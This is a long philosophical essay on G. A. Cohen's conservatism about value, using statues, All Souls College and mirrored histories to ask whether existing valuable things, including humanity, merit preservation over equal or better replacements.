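# Conservatism about value and the case for preserving humanity

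## Why an existing thing might matter beyond the value it contains

Conservatism about value is the view that there is reason to preserve an existing valuable thing even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Its best-known defender, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, called it "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), and he meant this bias to hold even when the replacement would be better. Philosophers have since debated whether there is any such reason and what it protects. Some think it protects humanity. If they are right, there might be reason to avoid human extinction even if beings as good as us, or better, would come afterwards.

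In the simplest case, a sculptor could make a slightly better statue than the fine one now standing in a square, but only by breaking up the old one for its stone. Nobody owns the old statue or is especially fond of it, the sculptor is certain to succeed, and everyone agrees that the new statue would be better. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, describe a grander version in which Michelangelo carved his David from a uniquely rare material and could now destroy it to make a still more beautiful Eve. Because the material is so rare, he can't have both statues.

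Whether anything is lost in an exchange may depend on what kind of value the thing has. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that you pick up a stranger's ten-dollar bill from the pavement just as your own ten-dollar bill blows away and lands in the stranger's hand. Neither of you has anything to regret. A banknote has instrumental value, meaning that it is good for what it gets you, and another note gets you the same. Most people would say the statue also has final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake. Cohen called this "intrinsic" value, but that word suggests that the value must come from a thing's inner nature, and Nebel points out that it needn't. A dress can be worth having for its own sake because it belonged to Princess Diana, though an identical dress from the same workshop would not be.

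A bearer of value is different from the value it bears. The statue is the bearer, and its beauty is some of the value. Someone can care about beauty without caring which objects have it. Nebel mentions a reading of Plato's *Symposium* on which this is the correct attitude even towards people, because one person's beauty is the same as another's, so beauty itself is what deserves love. Cohen thought this was backwards, and that someone who happily makes the swap has treated the old statue as a mere container. Two people can agree about how beautiful each statue is and still disagree about whether to swap them, because one cares about the statue and the other about the quantity of beauty in the square.

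Suppose the old statue has 100 units of value and the new one would have 103. If all we should do is bring about as much value as possible, the sculptor should replace the old statue. Its destruction counts as a loss of 100, but the new statue more than makes up for that, and the fact that the old one already exists counts for nothing. Nebel points out that the same reasoning can require classical utilitarians, who count only well-being, to end a worthwhile life in order to create a new one. It also seems to commit ideal utilitarians such as G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who count beauty and love as goods too, to destroying artworks and ending loving relationships whenever somewhat better ones would follow.

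A maximiser could reply that smashing a beautiful thing is vicious and that the vice makes the world worse. Nebel doubts this will always work, since it is hard to see the vice in someone who acts from a wish to bring about more good and succeeds. Sass offers a better reply in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, arguing that a maximiser can count historical significance as a source of final value. If the old statue has stood through a siege, for example, it might really be worth 110. Then the maximiser would keep it too, and there would be no disagreement to explain. This seems right for many real cases, so the example must be one where the new statue is worth more even after the old one's history is counted. The conservative reason is whatever still favours keeping the old statue in that case.

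Someone who accepts such a reason can still allow the exchange, because the reason is pro tanto: it counts for or against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. If the new statue were magnificent and the old one merely good, a conservative might let the sculptor proceed. Pugh and colleagues read Cohen this way, and add that the conservative would still see a loss to regret, while the maximiser would see only a gain.

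### The same choice for humanity

We can imagine a case like the statue's for humanity, in which human beings come to an end and other beings follow, whose lives go at least as well as ours would have gone and whose science, art and moral conduct are at least as good. A maximiser who accepts this description must say there is no reason to prefer that humanity continue, and must favour the handover if the successors would do even slightly better.

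This is extinction with successors. Most people who call human extinction a catastrophe probably have in mind extinction without successors, where no comparable beings follow. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) lists what philosophers have said would be lost in that case besides humanity itself. Some total utilitarians, who think that more happy lives always make the world better, point to the number of people who might otherwise have lived. One estimate is 10⁴⁵ per century in our galaxy alone, assuming that most of them would be digital people in computer simulations. Other philosophers mention projects passed from generation to generation, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, which would stay unfinished. Others worry that the only beings able to choose between right and wrong would be gone. Derek Parfit thought losses of this kind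 were so large that going from 99 per cent of humanity dying to 100 per cent would be much worse than going from peace to 99 per cent dying.

None of these losses has to occur if good successors arrive. They would have the happy lives, and they could finish the theory (or a better one) and tell right from wrong. Extinction without successors is therefore a poor test of conservatism about value. There may well be a conservative reason against it, but there are also several other reasons, some of them enormous, so a strong conviction that it would be terrible is very little evidence that humanity's own existence adds anything to the case against it. If good successors prevent the other losses, any remaining objection to extinction has to rest on something else.

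An objection to replacing humanity might rest on how humanity ends rather than on the loss of humanity itself. Torres separates going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the condition afterwards. If successors replace us by killing everyone, the killing is reason enough to object, without any theory about valuable things. To test whether the loss itself matters, we need a case in which no one dies early or suffers because of the ending. For example, people might freely and without regret have fewer children until none are born. Torres holds that the badness of extinction lies entirely in the process. If so, this ending would not be bad at all, whether or not anyone came after us, and there would be no conservative reason to prevent it.

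The test also depends on what counts as humanity. Torres notes that if "humanity" is defined narrowly, some views that usually count against extinction turn out to favour it. Total utilitarianism is a plausible example. A total utilitarian who would be horrified by the end of everything descended from us may, without any change of view, approve of the end of *Homo sapiens* if happier beings followed.

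### Where the view came from, and its distance from politics

Cohen was a man of the left, and he used the word "conservatism" partly to provoke. Otsuka (2012), in the *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of Cohen's writings, reports that Cohen remained adamantly opposed to the "large-C Conservatism" of the British Conservative Party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, political conservatives think their rivals exaggerate the power of theory and the perfectibility of human beings, and they prefer to rely on experience. Such a conservative distrusts the sculptor's promise of a better statue, but Cohen's reason for keeping the old one is supposed to hold even when the better one is guaranteed.

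The view protects only valuable things, so it is not a dislike of change as such. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Cohen excluded unjust social arrangements from its protection, even those with some good in them. The view also gives no reason against carving a second statue from fresh stone. It can even require action. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection, observes that Cohen's conservative must sometimes intervene to preserve a thing, not just refrain from destroying it. The claim is usually limited, too. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, defines the view with "somewhat" in brackets before "more valuable", which suggests that its supporters expect it to outweigh only modest gains in value.

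According to Otsuka, Cohen wrote the essay in response to a disputed proposal that All Souls College, Oxford, accept outside funds. Readers were discussing a draft called *A Truth in Conservatism* online in November 2007. Cohen sent a finished version to the editors of a volume in honour of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in March 2009 and died later that year. By then colleagues had persuaded him to replace All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college, for fear that critics would mock the argument as special pleading for an elite institution; Otsuka restored All Souls in the 2012 collection. Cohen discussed human beings only briefly, in remarks about artificial body parts and genetic engineering that Pugh and colleagues later developed into an argument about enhancement. Johann Frick made the fullest application to humanity in 2017. In Mogensen's summary, Frick argued that we should ensure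 our species' survival because humanity is valuable in itself. Mogensen thinks the conservative case for preserving humanity "has been overstated".

### Four questions

Much of the disagreement about both statues and humanity is over what exactly the valuable thing is, what would count as its survival, why there is reason to preserve it, and how much gain would outweigh that reason.

It is not obvious what bears the value. With the statue, it might be the block of stone or the work of art, and one can be lost while the other survives. With humanity, the candidates differ more. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and new people will have taken their places. If the bearers were only individual people, this ordinary turnover would already be a replacement of the kind that conservatives regret. So a conservative who wants to preserve humanity seems to need a bearer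 that lasts while its members come and go. Common speech more or less supplies one. The essay *'Humanity'* suggests that most people, when pressed, don't take the word to mean simply all living humans, and that it works more like the name of a corporate body. This usage doesn't settle whether such a body really exists, or whether it has final value beyond that of its members.

Whether the bearer of value survives depends on what it is, but knowing what it is doesn't settle the question. Mogensen describes a future with no human organisms and billions upon billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of human beings long ago and each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. He expects conservatives to judge whether humanity has survived by mental and physical similarity to present-day people, in which case these minds might qualify and radically alien descendants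 would not. Someone who cares that good values govern the future could accept very alien descendants, provided we could endorse each change along the way. The conservative would classify a future with such descendants as extinction with successors, while the other person would classify it as survival, and a dispute over whether to prevent it could easily be a dispute over that classification.

Cohen distinguished valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, whatever its relation to you (particular valuing), from valuing it because of its special relation to you, as a bride might value her wedding dress (personal valuing). Quigley instead grounds the reason to preserve things in psychology, since people become attached to the valuable things in their lives and find it painful to sever an attachment. The choice of ground affects how far the reason extends. The pain of a severed attachment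 is no reason to protect a statue that nobody has seen, and it is unclear how it could be a reason to preserve humanity once the last attached person had died. Pugh and colleagues give an example which suggests that mere existence is not the ground either, or at least that it does not count for much. Suppose Michelangelo finishes the Eve without harming the David, and immediately thinks of something better that he could make only by destroying the Eve. There seems to be far less reason to spare the Eve than to spare the David, though both exist and both are beautiful, because the Eve has no history. There is also a dispute about the form of the reason. Bader takes Cohen to be giving existing things a quantity of extra value, and thinks it more promising to say that they have a status we ought to respect.

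If the reason is a quantity, the remaining question has a simple form. Bader writes Δ(x) for the extra weight that an existing thing x gets, so that a replacement y should take its place only when

y − x > Δ(x).

If the old statue is worth 100 and the new one 103, a Δ of 10 is enough to save the old one, but it would not be enough if the new one were worth 115. Cohen would not say how large this weight was. In the 2007 draft, he compared philosophers like himself to people who care more about a cake's ingredients than about their proportions. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, liked the paper but objected to this, arguing that how much one value weighs against another is itself a philosophical question.

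Bader asks whether Δ depends on the thing's value and, if so, how. For humanity, this may be the question that matters most. Suppose that humanity is worth a million on the scale that gives the statue 100. If Δ is 10 for every valuable thing, the statue is safe from any replacement up to a tenth better, while humanity is safe only from successors who improve on it by less than one part in a hundred thousand. If Δ is instead a tenth of the thing's value, both are safe from replacements up to a tenth better. The statue gets a bonus of 10 either way, so even someone entirely convinced about the statue may not know which version is true.

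## All Souls College: Cohen's argument for keeping what we have

All Souls is an Oxford college without undergraduates, and Cohen held a chair there until he retired in 2008. It could probably be better as a place of research. Sass calls its traditions "rather insular" and imagines reforms that would bring it into line with modern research universities. If the fellows adopted all of these reforms and scholarship improved, the college its members know would be gone, though its buildings and name would remain. Cohen thought All Souls would have good reason to refuse at least some changes of this kind.

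Cohen could accept that a college has a purpose and might not be worth keeping if it stopped serving it. But in a passage that Sass quotes, he argued that the reason for keeping a thing can be stronger than its service to its purpose would explain. A village pub may have to sell beer to be worth saving, but selling more beer doesn't strengthen the case for saving it. Cohen thought we devalue what we have if we keep it "only so long as nothing even slightly more valuable comes along".

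A commenter on Harry's post, who had read half the draft, pointed out that the independence Cohen admired in All Souls depended on the college's investments, and suspected Cohen of turning a preference he couldn't justify into a theory. Anyone who defends his own workplace invites this suspicion, so it matters how much of the argument still applies to things in which nobody has a personal stake.

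### Particular value, personal value and the given

A fellow who has dined at All Souls for thirty years may love it because it is his college. A stranger who has never been to Oxford can't value it in this way, but might still think it would be a pity to lose a good college of such an unusual kind. Cohen calls the fellow's love personal valuing and the stranger's regret particular valuing.

Most of the essay is about particular valuing rather than personal valuing. Mogensen notes that personal valuing is agent-relative, so whether you have reason to keep something depends on your own relation to it. If Cohen had shown only that fellows have reason to keep their college, outsiders could ignore his argument. Similarly, an argument that humans have reason to be loyal to humanity might not persuade an impartial observer or one of our successors.

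Cohen's third idea, which he treated more briefly, is that we should accept some things as given. Bader explains this as taking things as they come, without regarding them as material for us to shape. A newly elected fellow, for example, might reasonably see All Souls as something to join rather than revise. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson bases a whole outlook on appreciating the given world in this way (Nebel uses the same name for a different view). McPherson also thinks this appreciation conflicts with Cohen's luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. The two might conflict because an egalitarian who wants to undo the effects of luck will not take very much as given.

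The three ideas appear together at the start of the essay, where Cohen borrows Hegel's notion of being at home in something other than oneself. In the passage reproduced in the *Editor's Preface*, he lists "accepting the given", "valuing the valuable" and "valuing the valued", and says that in each case "the subject is at peace with the object". Valuing the valuable is particular valuing, and valuing the valued is personal valuing.

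Particular valuing may not be independent of the other two ideas. Quigley tries to explain it through them, relying heavily on people's attachments. On that approach, the stranger's reason to keep All Souls is largely that the fellows would suffer if it changed. A maximiser could agree, because they would weigh that suffering like any other harm.

A workshop that Cohen attended in October 2008 provides some evidence on whether attachment is necessary. Chappell (2008), in *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, reports that one participant felt no pull to cherish valuable things so far away that no signal could pass between them and us, and thought we would feel no regret if God told us he had replaced them with something better. Chappell thought of an Antarctic lake that had been frozen for millennia. Exposing its unknown organisms to radiation, or to a virus that caused beneficial mutations, might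 make them more interesting, yet the idea seems repugnant even though nobody has any connection with them. He wondered whether our interference creates the connection, since it seems less bad for God to change the organisms before anyone has discovered the lake.

If these reactions are reliable, existence alone is not enough, and some contact with us is needed too. We could still have a reason to preserve humanity, but it would be harder to claim that everyone has that reason, whoever and wherever they are. The reactions may not be reliable, though. Chappell also mentions Peter Singer's suspicion that they reveal only contingent human biases, although Chappell himself found some theoretical appeal in the thought that a valuable thing deserves to be cherished as the particular thing it is.

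### Treating a painting as a vessel

Cohen had an argument as well as examples. You do not cherish a Tintoretto, he wrote in a passage that Chappell quotes, if you "happily replace it by a slightly better Picasso". You have then treated the Tintoretto as having merely the instrumental value of "a vessel of aesthetic value". The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. A thing with final value is worth cherishing.
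2. If a thing is worth cherishing, there is reason to regret its destruction as such, even when something better takes its place.
3. A person who cares only about the amount of value in the world has no reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing when its replacement is at least as valuable.
4. So this person fails to treat valuable things as worth cherishing, and treats them as vessels instead.
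5. We ought to treat them as worth cherishing, and so we ought to be biased in favour of keeping them.

Cohen observed that when you acquire something, you can properly say that you will value it until something better comes along, but you can't properly say "I shall cherish this until something better comes along". That sentence might correctly predict how you will behave, but it couldn't express a decision to cherish.

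One commenter on Chappell's post objected that the argument depended entirely on the word "happily". People do give up things they cherish for something better, reluctantly and with great regret, and it seems odd to say that they never cherished them. This looks right, and it exposes a gap between steps 4 and 5. The first four steps support, at most, the conclusion that the owner of the Tintoretto should regret losing it, but step 5 requires the owner sometimes to refuse the exchange. Someone could accept the duty to regret the loss and still make the exchange every time, with regret.

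Chappell replied by asking whether this is plausible "even for marginal improvements". He also distinguished passing something up from giving it up. If you have neither painting, you can cheerfully choose the Picasso. The choice becomes hard once you have the Tintoretto, so the difficulty doesn't come from the paintings themselves. Likewise, you might take a better-paid job over one in which you would make more friends, but giving up a friend you already have for money is very different.

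The contrast is real, but in both examples you already have a relation to the thing, because you own the painting and know the friend. Personal valuing alone could explain the contrast. To support particular valuing, we would need someone with no connection to either painting who still thinks it wrong to destroy the Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso. Some people will have that reaction, though it is surely weaker than the reaction about the friend.

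Chappell himself later defended the maximiser. Critics often accuse utilitarians of treating people as mere "receptacles of value", which is close to Cohen's complaint about the Tintoretto. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell concedes that some crude forms of utilitarianism deserve the accusation and proposes another form, "token-pluralistic utilitarianism", that he thinks does not. A token is an individual instance of a type, and on this view each person's well-being is a separate thing to care about.

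Suppose a doctor can save only one of two strangers, whose lives would go equally well. A crude utilitarian doctor wants as much well-being as possible, sees that the total is the same either way, and feels no more conflict than someone choosing between two ten-dollar bills. A token-pluralistic doctor wants the first stranger to live and, separately, wants the second to live, so either choice leaves one desire unsatisfied. Chappell, in *Separate people have independent value*, describes this as keeping commensurability without fungibility. The doctor can weigh one life against another without regarding them as interchangeable, and would feel a different loss depending on who died.

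Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's objection that the crude view, on which someone values total well-being for its own sake and each individual's well-being only as a means, is a straw man. The total just is everyone's well-being taken together. But the crude attitude seems possible, since Chappell (2009), in *equal vs identical value*, admitted to valuing each chicken's welfare only as a means to the welfare of animals in the aggregate. He did not think a utilitarian had to feel the same about people.

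Chappell's proposal concerns people's well-being, but nothing seems to prevent a maximiser from caring about artworks or colleges in the same way. Such a maximiser would want both All Souls to survive and the better college to exist. When the reforms went through, the maximiser would have a real loss to regret, which the better college would outweigh but not cancel. This answers step 3, because someone who always brings about the most value would still have reason to regret the destruction of a particular thing. But they would make the exchange, however small the gain. So Chappell's reply removes Cohen's main argument for a bias without showing that there is no such bias. Applied to humanity, the reply would allow us to mourn our own disappearance and still favour successors who did very slightly better.

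### The limits Cohen set

Cohen's bias holds only "within limits", and he left the limits vague. Commenting on Harry's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka thought that Cohen's excuse for this confused a lack of interest in how values weigh against each other with a lack of interest in *exactly* how they do. Philosophers often discuss whether equality outweighs utility, for example, so they are interested in weights. But Hurka allowed that exact comparisons may need a sensitivity to context that philosophical training doesn't provide. Even so, a defender of Cohen needs to give some account of the general shape of the bias.

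Bader shows how much the shape of the bonus could matter when we can't save everything. Suppose a fire threatens one masterpiece worth 100 and a storeroom of twelve modest pictures worth 10 each, or 120 in all. If every existing work gets a bonus of 10, the storeroom comes to 240 and the masterpiece to 110. If the bonus instead rises steeply with value, giving the masterpiece 50 and each modest picture 0.5, the masterpiece comes to 150 and the storeroom to 126. Conservatives could therefore disagree about which to save, and those who accept the steeper bonus would save the masterpiece even though the storeroom is worth more before any bonus is added.

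Cohen excludes unjust arrangements from the bias. Mogensen takes this to mean that the bias protects what is valuable on the whole, not everything that is valuable in some respect. If a college's charm depended on keeping out people who deserved to be there, that charm would not be enough for the bias to protect the college.

Products of injustice are a harder case for Cohen's view. At the 2008 workshop, one participant observed that we may now be glad of the pyramids, even though nobody should have tolerated the slave labour used to build them. As Chappell remembers it, Cohen replied that only personal value gives us reason to be especially glad that history turned out as it did, as when parents are glad that their own children were born. Particular value gives us reason to preserve the pyramids, but not to welcome how they came about. Chappell suspected that Cohen wouldn't even object to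 time travellers who arranged for something better to be built in the first place. If this is right, a conservative can want humanity to last without thinking it was lucky that human beings evolved rather than some better species.

Bader asks why the bias should apply only to good things. If existing good things count for extra, perhaps existing bad things should count as extra bad, and we should be keener to get rid of them. Suppose an ugly building is worth −10 but counts as −13 because it exists. Replacing it with one worth −12 would then look like an improvement. Once the new building exists, it counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 would also look like an improvement. A town could go on like this until it was hideous, even though each replacement seemed to make it better. Cohen can avoid this by limiting the bias to good things, but Bader is right that the difference needs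 an explanation.

Cohen extended the bias to future things, which he thought could be "subject to the same abuse, and the same respect, now, as present ones". Otherwise, a conservative today would have no more reason to protect next century's colleges from replacement than to protect colleges that will never exist. But Cohen can't have meant to include every possible future thing, or the better college would get the same protection as All Souls. Bader therefore takes him to mean things that will exist whatever we choose.

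This has an odd consequence when a replacement is inevitable. If All Souls will turn into a particular other college whatever anyone does, both colleges exist independently of our choice, so the bias applies to both, and Bader concludes that no loss of particular value is left to regret. He then supposes that we can choose which of two possible new colleges replaces it. One of them will exist whatever we choose, so it seems we still shouldn't regret the end of All Souls. But then the bias seems to favour having some college in its place rather than any particular college, which is the opposite of what Cohen wanted. Someone who cared about All Souls separately from its successors, in the way Chappell describes, could still regret its end.

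### Whether a maximiser could keep All Souls

Cohen wrote that "value-maximizing consequentialism" stands in "especially sharp contrast" with his conservatism. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is, and the maximising version requires the best available outcome. The contrast seems obvious at first, because a maximiser would reform All Souls if that would make the college even slightly better.

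Sass doubts that the example shows this. History may add to the final value of All Souls, as it did for the statue that stood through a siege, and the college's traditions may also raise morale and strengthen the members' loyalty to one another. With these added to the value of its research, the existing college might be better than the reformed one. Sass's rule for the maximiser is to keep an existing thing if its total value, final and instrumental, is greater than the replacement's, and otherwise to replace it. This rule is sensible for a beautiful historic building that is also a fire hazard, because it gives the building's history a lot of weight, but not unlimited weight.

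As with the statue, the conservative can stipulate that the replacement is better. Sass imagines an old building whose value comes from its beauty and history, and a new one whose value comes from being a convenient office. If the two are equally valuable, there still seems to be more reason to regret destroying the old building than not putting up the new one. It would be surprising if this preference vanished once the new building was a thousandth of a unit better. But a maximiser can say that people who react this way haven't really accepted the stipulation and still think of the old building as worth more.

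Sass's next move is to suggest that the reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than the reason to create it would have been. He illustrates the pattern with these weights, which fit his example of a cathedral that a town could demolish to make room for a theme park:

| | Reason to preserve it | Reason to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 98 | 90 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

If neither existed, the town should build the theme park, because the reason to create it (95) is stronger than the reason to create the cathedral (90). If the cathedral is already there, the town should keep it, because the reason to preserve it (98) is stronger than the reason to create the theme park (95). If value corresponds to the reason to create, the theme park is better by 5. If value corresponds to the average of the two reasons, the cathedral scores 94 and the theme park is better by 1. Either way,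 the town has stronger reason to keep the less valuable thing. The maximiser could avoid this result by holding that value corresponds only to the reason to preserve, but Sass finds this hard to believe, because maximisers usually think of value as something to bring about.

To show that the cathedral's advantage isn't simply its age, Sass compares it with a future cathedral that would become equally historic. Planning rules would delay the theme park's opening until the new cathedral was as historic as the old one is now. He still finds it plausible that we have more reason to preserve the existing cathedral than to build the future one. He finds the intuition starker with a war memorial. A town might reasonably build a theme park instead of a memorial, but tearing down an existing memorial to make way for a theme park seems grossly disrespectful to the dead.

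The memorial probably produces the strongest reaction of these cases, but it may not be the best evidence for Cohen, because tearing it down is wrong in large part for insulting the people it commemorates. Sass explains the asymmetry through respect. He thinks we may have a duty to respect our cultural heritage, and that we do so more by looking after the things that put us in touch with it than by making new ones. This fits cathedrals and old colleges well. It is less obvious how it would apply to humanity, which is, if anything, the group that relics put in touch with its past, rather than a relic itself.

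A maximiser might try to explain the asymmetry by saying that existence itself adds value. Sass replies that philosophers don't usually regard existence as a property, and that it would be strange for it to add value to cathedrals but not to cinemas. Bader objects that the replacement would also gain this added value once it existed. In the earlier example of statues worth 100 and 103, a bonus of 10 for existing would make the old statue worth 110 before the exchange, so we would be right to keep it. But if we made the exchange anyway, the new statue would get the bonus too. Looking back, we should then be pleased with the exchange, because we lost 110 and gained 113.

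Mogensen thinks Cohen's inference is invalid in any case. Conservatism about value concerns how we should respond to particular things, whereas a consequentialist ranks whole outcomes. To get from "the new statue is more valuable" to "the outcome with the new statue is better", we have to assume that the value of an outcome depends only on how valuable the things in it are. A consequentialist can reject that assumption and give weight to how long valuable things last when ranking possible histories.

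Mogensen gives no formula, but we can make a simple one by subtracting 10 from a history's score each time someone destroys a valuable thing. Keeping the old statue then scores 100, and replacing it scores 103 minus 10, or 93. A maximiser who ranks histories this way will keep the statue. Bader's problem about hindsight also disappears, because the deduction is for the destruction and stays however long the new statue stands.

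The same formula helps with another of Bader's puzzles. Suppose the sculptor could replace the old statue with one worth 105 or one worth 112. The second would improve on the old one by more than 10, so he should make that one, for a score of 102. If he makes the first instead, the score is 95. Destroying it to make the better one would then bring the total to two destructions and the score to only 92, so he should leave it alone. Bader finds it strange that making the worse statue seems to stop being a mistake once the sculptor has done it. On this ranking it is still a mistake, since 95 is less than 102, but correcting it would mean destroying another statue.

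Mogensen notes that conservatism could resist this treatment if each of us had reason to conserve only what exists in our own time. People at different times would then have different aims, and no single ranking of histories could capture them all. But Cohen rejected that view by treating present and future things alike, which makes it easier for a consequentialist to adopt his conservatism.

Cohen may not have minded, since according to Bader he wanted particular value to be compatible with consequentialism, and he thought the bias could help decide which of several existing things to save. His view would then contrast sharply only with maximisers who count the value that things contain but not the loss of the things themselves. Which of these people we call maximisers of value may be partly a matter of words. Someone at the 2008 workshop pointed out that if "valuable" just means "what we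 have reason to want", any reason to prefer the old statue automatically makes it more valuable. Chappell suggested that Cohen could reserve "valuable" for impersonal reasons and leave room for other reasons to prefer the lesser good.

The views differ more substantially if vandals are about to smash two fine statues and will stop only if you smash a third that is just as good. The maximiser who subtracts 10 for every destruction tells you to smash the third, because one loss is better than two. Someone who agrees with Bader that existing things have a status to respect may refuse. Cohen was willing to weigh existing things against each other, which suggests he might side with the maximiser. The disagreement would rarely affect what we should do about humanity, because there is no second humanity to save by destroying ours.

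## Two histories with equal value: a test of the conservative reason

When the fellows reform All Souls, they lose both a particular college and a distinctive kind of value, that of an eccentric old community of scholars. A better research institute would have none of that value, so the example is a poor test of conservatism. O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues more generally that our reactions to cases like Cohen's don't favour conservatism over more ordinary views.

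All Souls might, for example, have 60 units of value as a place of research and 40 as the home of an unusual way of life, while the reformed college would have 103 units of the first kind and none of the second. A maximiser who believes in several kinds of value will reform the college to gain 3 units, but can still regret the lost 40, because more research does not replace the way of life that was lost. Another non-conservative might leave the college alone because a world with both kinds of value seems better than a world with only one but, like the maximiser, would not think it matters that All Souls already exists.

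A remark from the 2008 workshop fits this diagnosis. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* reports one participant's observation that replacing a rosebush in your garden with an equally beautiful one is harmless, but changing the whole garden seems to involve a real loss. Cohen tried to explain away the reaction to the rosebush, but there is no need to if the kind of value is what matters. The new rosebush has the same kind of beauty as the old one, whereas a new garden may have a different character altogether. To test whether existence itself matters, we need a case in which both the kinds and the amounts of value stay the same.

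### Which things the reason protects

We also need a more exact statement of what the conservative believes. Cohen's thesis can be tightened in stages, roughly as follows:

- **C1.** There is reason to preserve some valuable things, even when more valuable things could take their place.
- **C2.** This reason protects valuable things that exist now.
- **C3.** This reason protects valuable things that exist now or will come into existence whatever we do.

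C1 leaves open which things it protects. Three statues show why this is a problem. The first stands in the square today. A sculptor in another town will finish the second next year, whatever we do. The third is a better statue that we could make only by breaking up the first.

| | Exists today | Exists next year | Protected by C2 | Protected by C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old statue | Yes | Only if we keep it | Yes | Yes |
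| Statue under way elsewhere | No | Yes, whatever we do | No | Yes |
| Better statue | No | Only if we destroy the old one | No | No |

C3 matches Bader's reading of Cohen, on which the bias covers future things only if they will exist whatever we choose. C2 is narrower, and would give a conservative today no reason to object to a plan to smash the second statue the day after its unveiling. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, states the principle for things that "currently exist", as C2 does, but adds in a note that Cohen's view favours what is actual, not only what is present. In Chappell's terms, a thing's value makes the prospect of it more attractive before it exists, and also makes it worth keeping once it does.

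C3 treats humanity and future people differently. Whether most of the people who will live in the next century come to exist depends on what we do now, because small changes in our actions affect who meets whom and which children they have. C3 therefore gives those people no protection as individuals. Humanity already exists, so C3 protects it if it is valuable in its own right.

### Mirrored Histories

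O'Brien's own case compares two histories that differ only in whether a valuable object is gained or lost. In the first, the object begins to exist at a time t and then lasts for ever. In the second, the same sort of object has always existed and ends at t.

Each history is the other one run backwards. If the object is worth 1 unit a year, each history contains a thousand units in the period from a thousand years before t to a thousand years after it. The totals are also equal for any other period that extends equally far on both sides of t. Both histories contain the same kind of value and the same number of valuable things. A view that ranks histories by how much value they contain, or by how many kinds, therefore gives no reason to prefer either.

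The conservative can distinguish the two histories. In the second, a valuable thing exists at every moment before t, so there is a reason for it to continue, but it doesn't. In the first, nothing of value is ever lost. No object existed before t, but under C3 merely possible things have no claim to exist, so its absence went against no conservative reason.

Historical value can't explain this preference, though it could in the case of the old college. If things become more valuable as they age, the object in the second history has more of this value, since it is infinitely old at every moment. Someone who still prefers the first history must care about something besides the value that age brings.

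O'Brien claims only that if you share Cohen's attitude, your judgment about the two histories supports his thesis over a wide range of other views. The case is better at showing what conservatives are committed to than at persuading others. It gives someone with no preference between the histories no argument for forming one, and it is easy to feel little about a single object alone in an endless universe.

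### Other reasons to prefer the first history

Even a person who prefers the first history may not be a conservative, because the preference could have at least five other explanations. One is a bias towards the future. Most people would rather learn that their painful operation took place yesterday than that it will happen tomorrow, and they may similarly prefer good things to be in the future. If you imagine yourself at t, the first history has all its value ahead of you and the second has all of it behind you.

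We may also care about the shape of a history. Philosophers such as David Velleman have argued that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even when both contain the same total of good moments. The first history gets better at t, and the second gets worse.

We can test both ideas by adding bonfires to the histories. As Nebel notes, Cohen accepted that bonfires by nature go out, so a conservative has no complaint when one does. The first history now has a bonfire every night before t, and the second has one every night after t. Each night's fire is exactly as valuable as a night of the object, so both histories have the same constant value before and after t. The conservative should still prefer the history in which the object is never lost. If your preference disappears when the bonfires are added, it probably came from the shape or from the bias towards the future.

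A third explanation appeals to waste. In the second history, the object could have gone on existing after t but did not, so a possible good went unrealized. But the first history contains just as much waste, because the object could have existed throughout the time before t and did not. One might reply that this particular object could not have been made earlier, just as some philosophers say that you could not have been born a thousand years before you were. But we can stipulate that it could have been, perhaps because the stone and the sculptor were available all along. Anyone who still minds only the later waste seems to be relying on the conservative reason.

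The fourth explanation is that we welcome new things, and something new arrives only in the first history. This could produce the preference, but it would be a strange explanation of Cohen's attitude, because someone who enjoys new things should be keener than the maximiser to break up the old statue for something new. We need a different explanation for someone who both prefers the first history and wants to keep the old statue.

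The last explanation is the hardest to rule out. Perhaps the destruction of a valuable thing is simply bad, and we have no further reason to preserve things because they exist. On this mere destruction view, we should prefer the first history because only the second contains an ending, which is almost the conservative's reason. Adding bonfires makes no difference, because the same number go out in each history. O'Brien thinks Mirrored Histories suggests a different explanation of apparently conservative judgments, one that deserves consideration in its own right, and the mere destruction view is a natural candidate.

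### What is wrong with destruction

The two views disagree about whether to make something in the first place. Suppose a paper lantern would give 6 units of value in all and would then certainly burn. If every destruction subtracts 10 units from a history's score, making the lantern scores −4 and not making it scores 0. The mere destruction view can therefore favour never creating a thing whose whole existence would have been good. A conservative who accepts C3 has no such reason against making the lantern, because there is nothing to protect before it exists.

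The maximiser in the last section, who subtracted 10 whenever someone destroyed a valuable thing, gets the same result when the lantern's owner will burn it. But to explain the preference in Mirrored Histories, the view has to subtract whenever a valuable thing ends, even if it merely crumbles or fades, because the object in that case may end without anyone doing anything to it. Subtracting only when someone destroys the thing would soften the view but leave that preference unexplained.

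Counting every ending gives us an odd reason to keep the old statue in ordinary cases. Most statues will crumble eventually. If we keep the old one, it scores 100 less 10 for its eventual end, or 90. If we replace it, we get 103 less 10 for each of two endings, or 83. Keeping the old statue still scores higher, but it was going to end anyway, so the extra deduction for replacing it comes from making another statue that will also end. The same objection would apply to carving a second statue from fresh stone, which Cohen did not object to.

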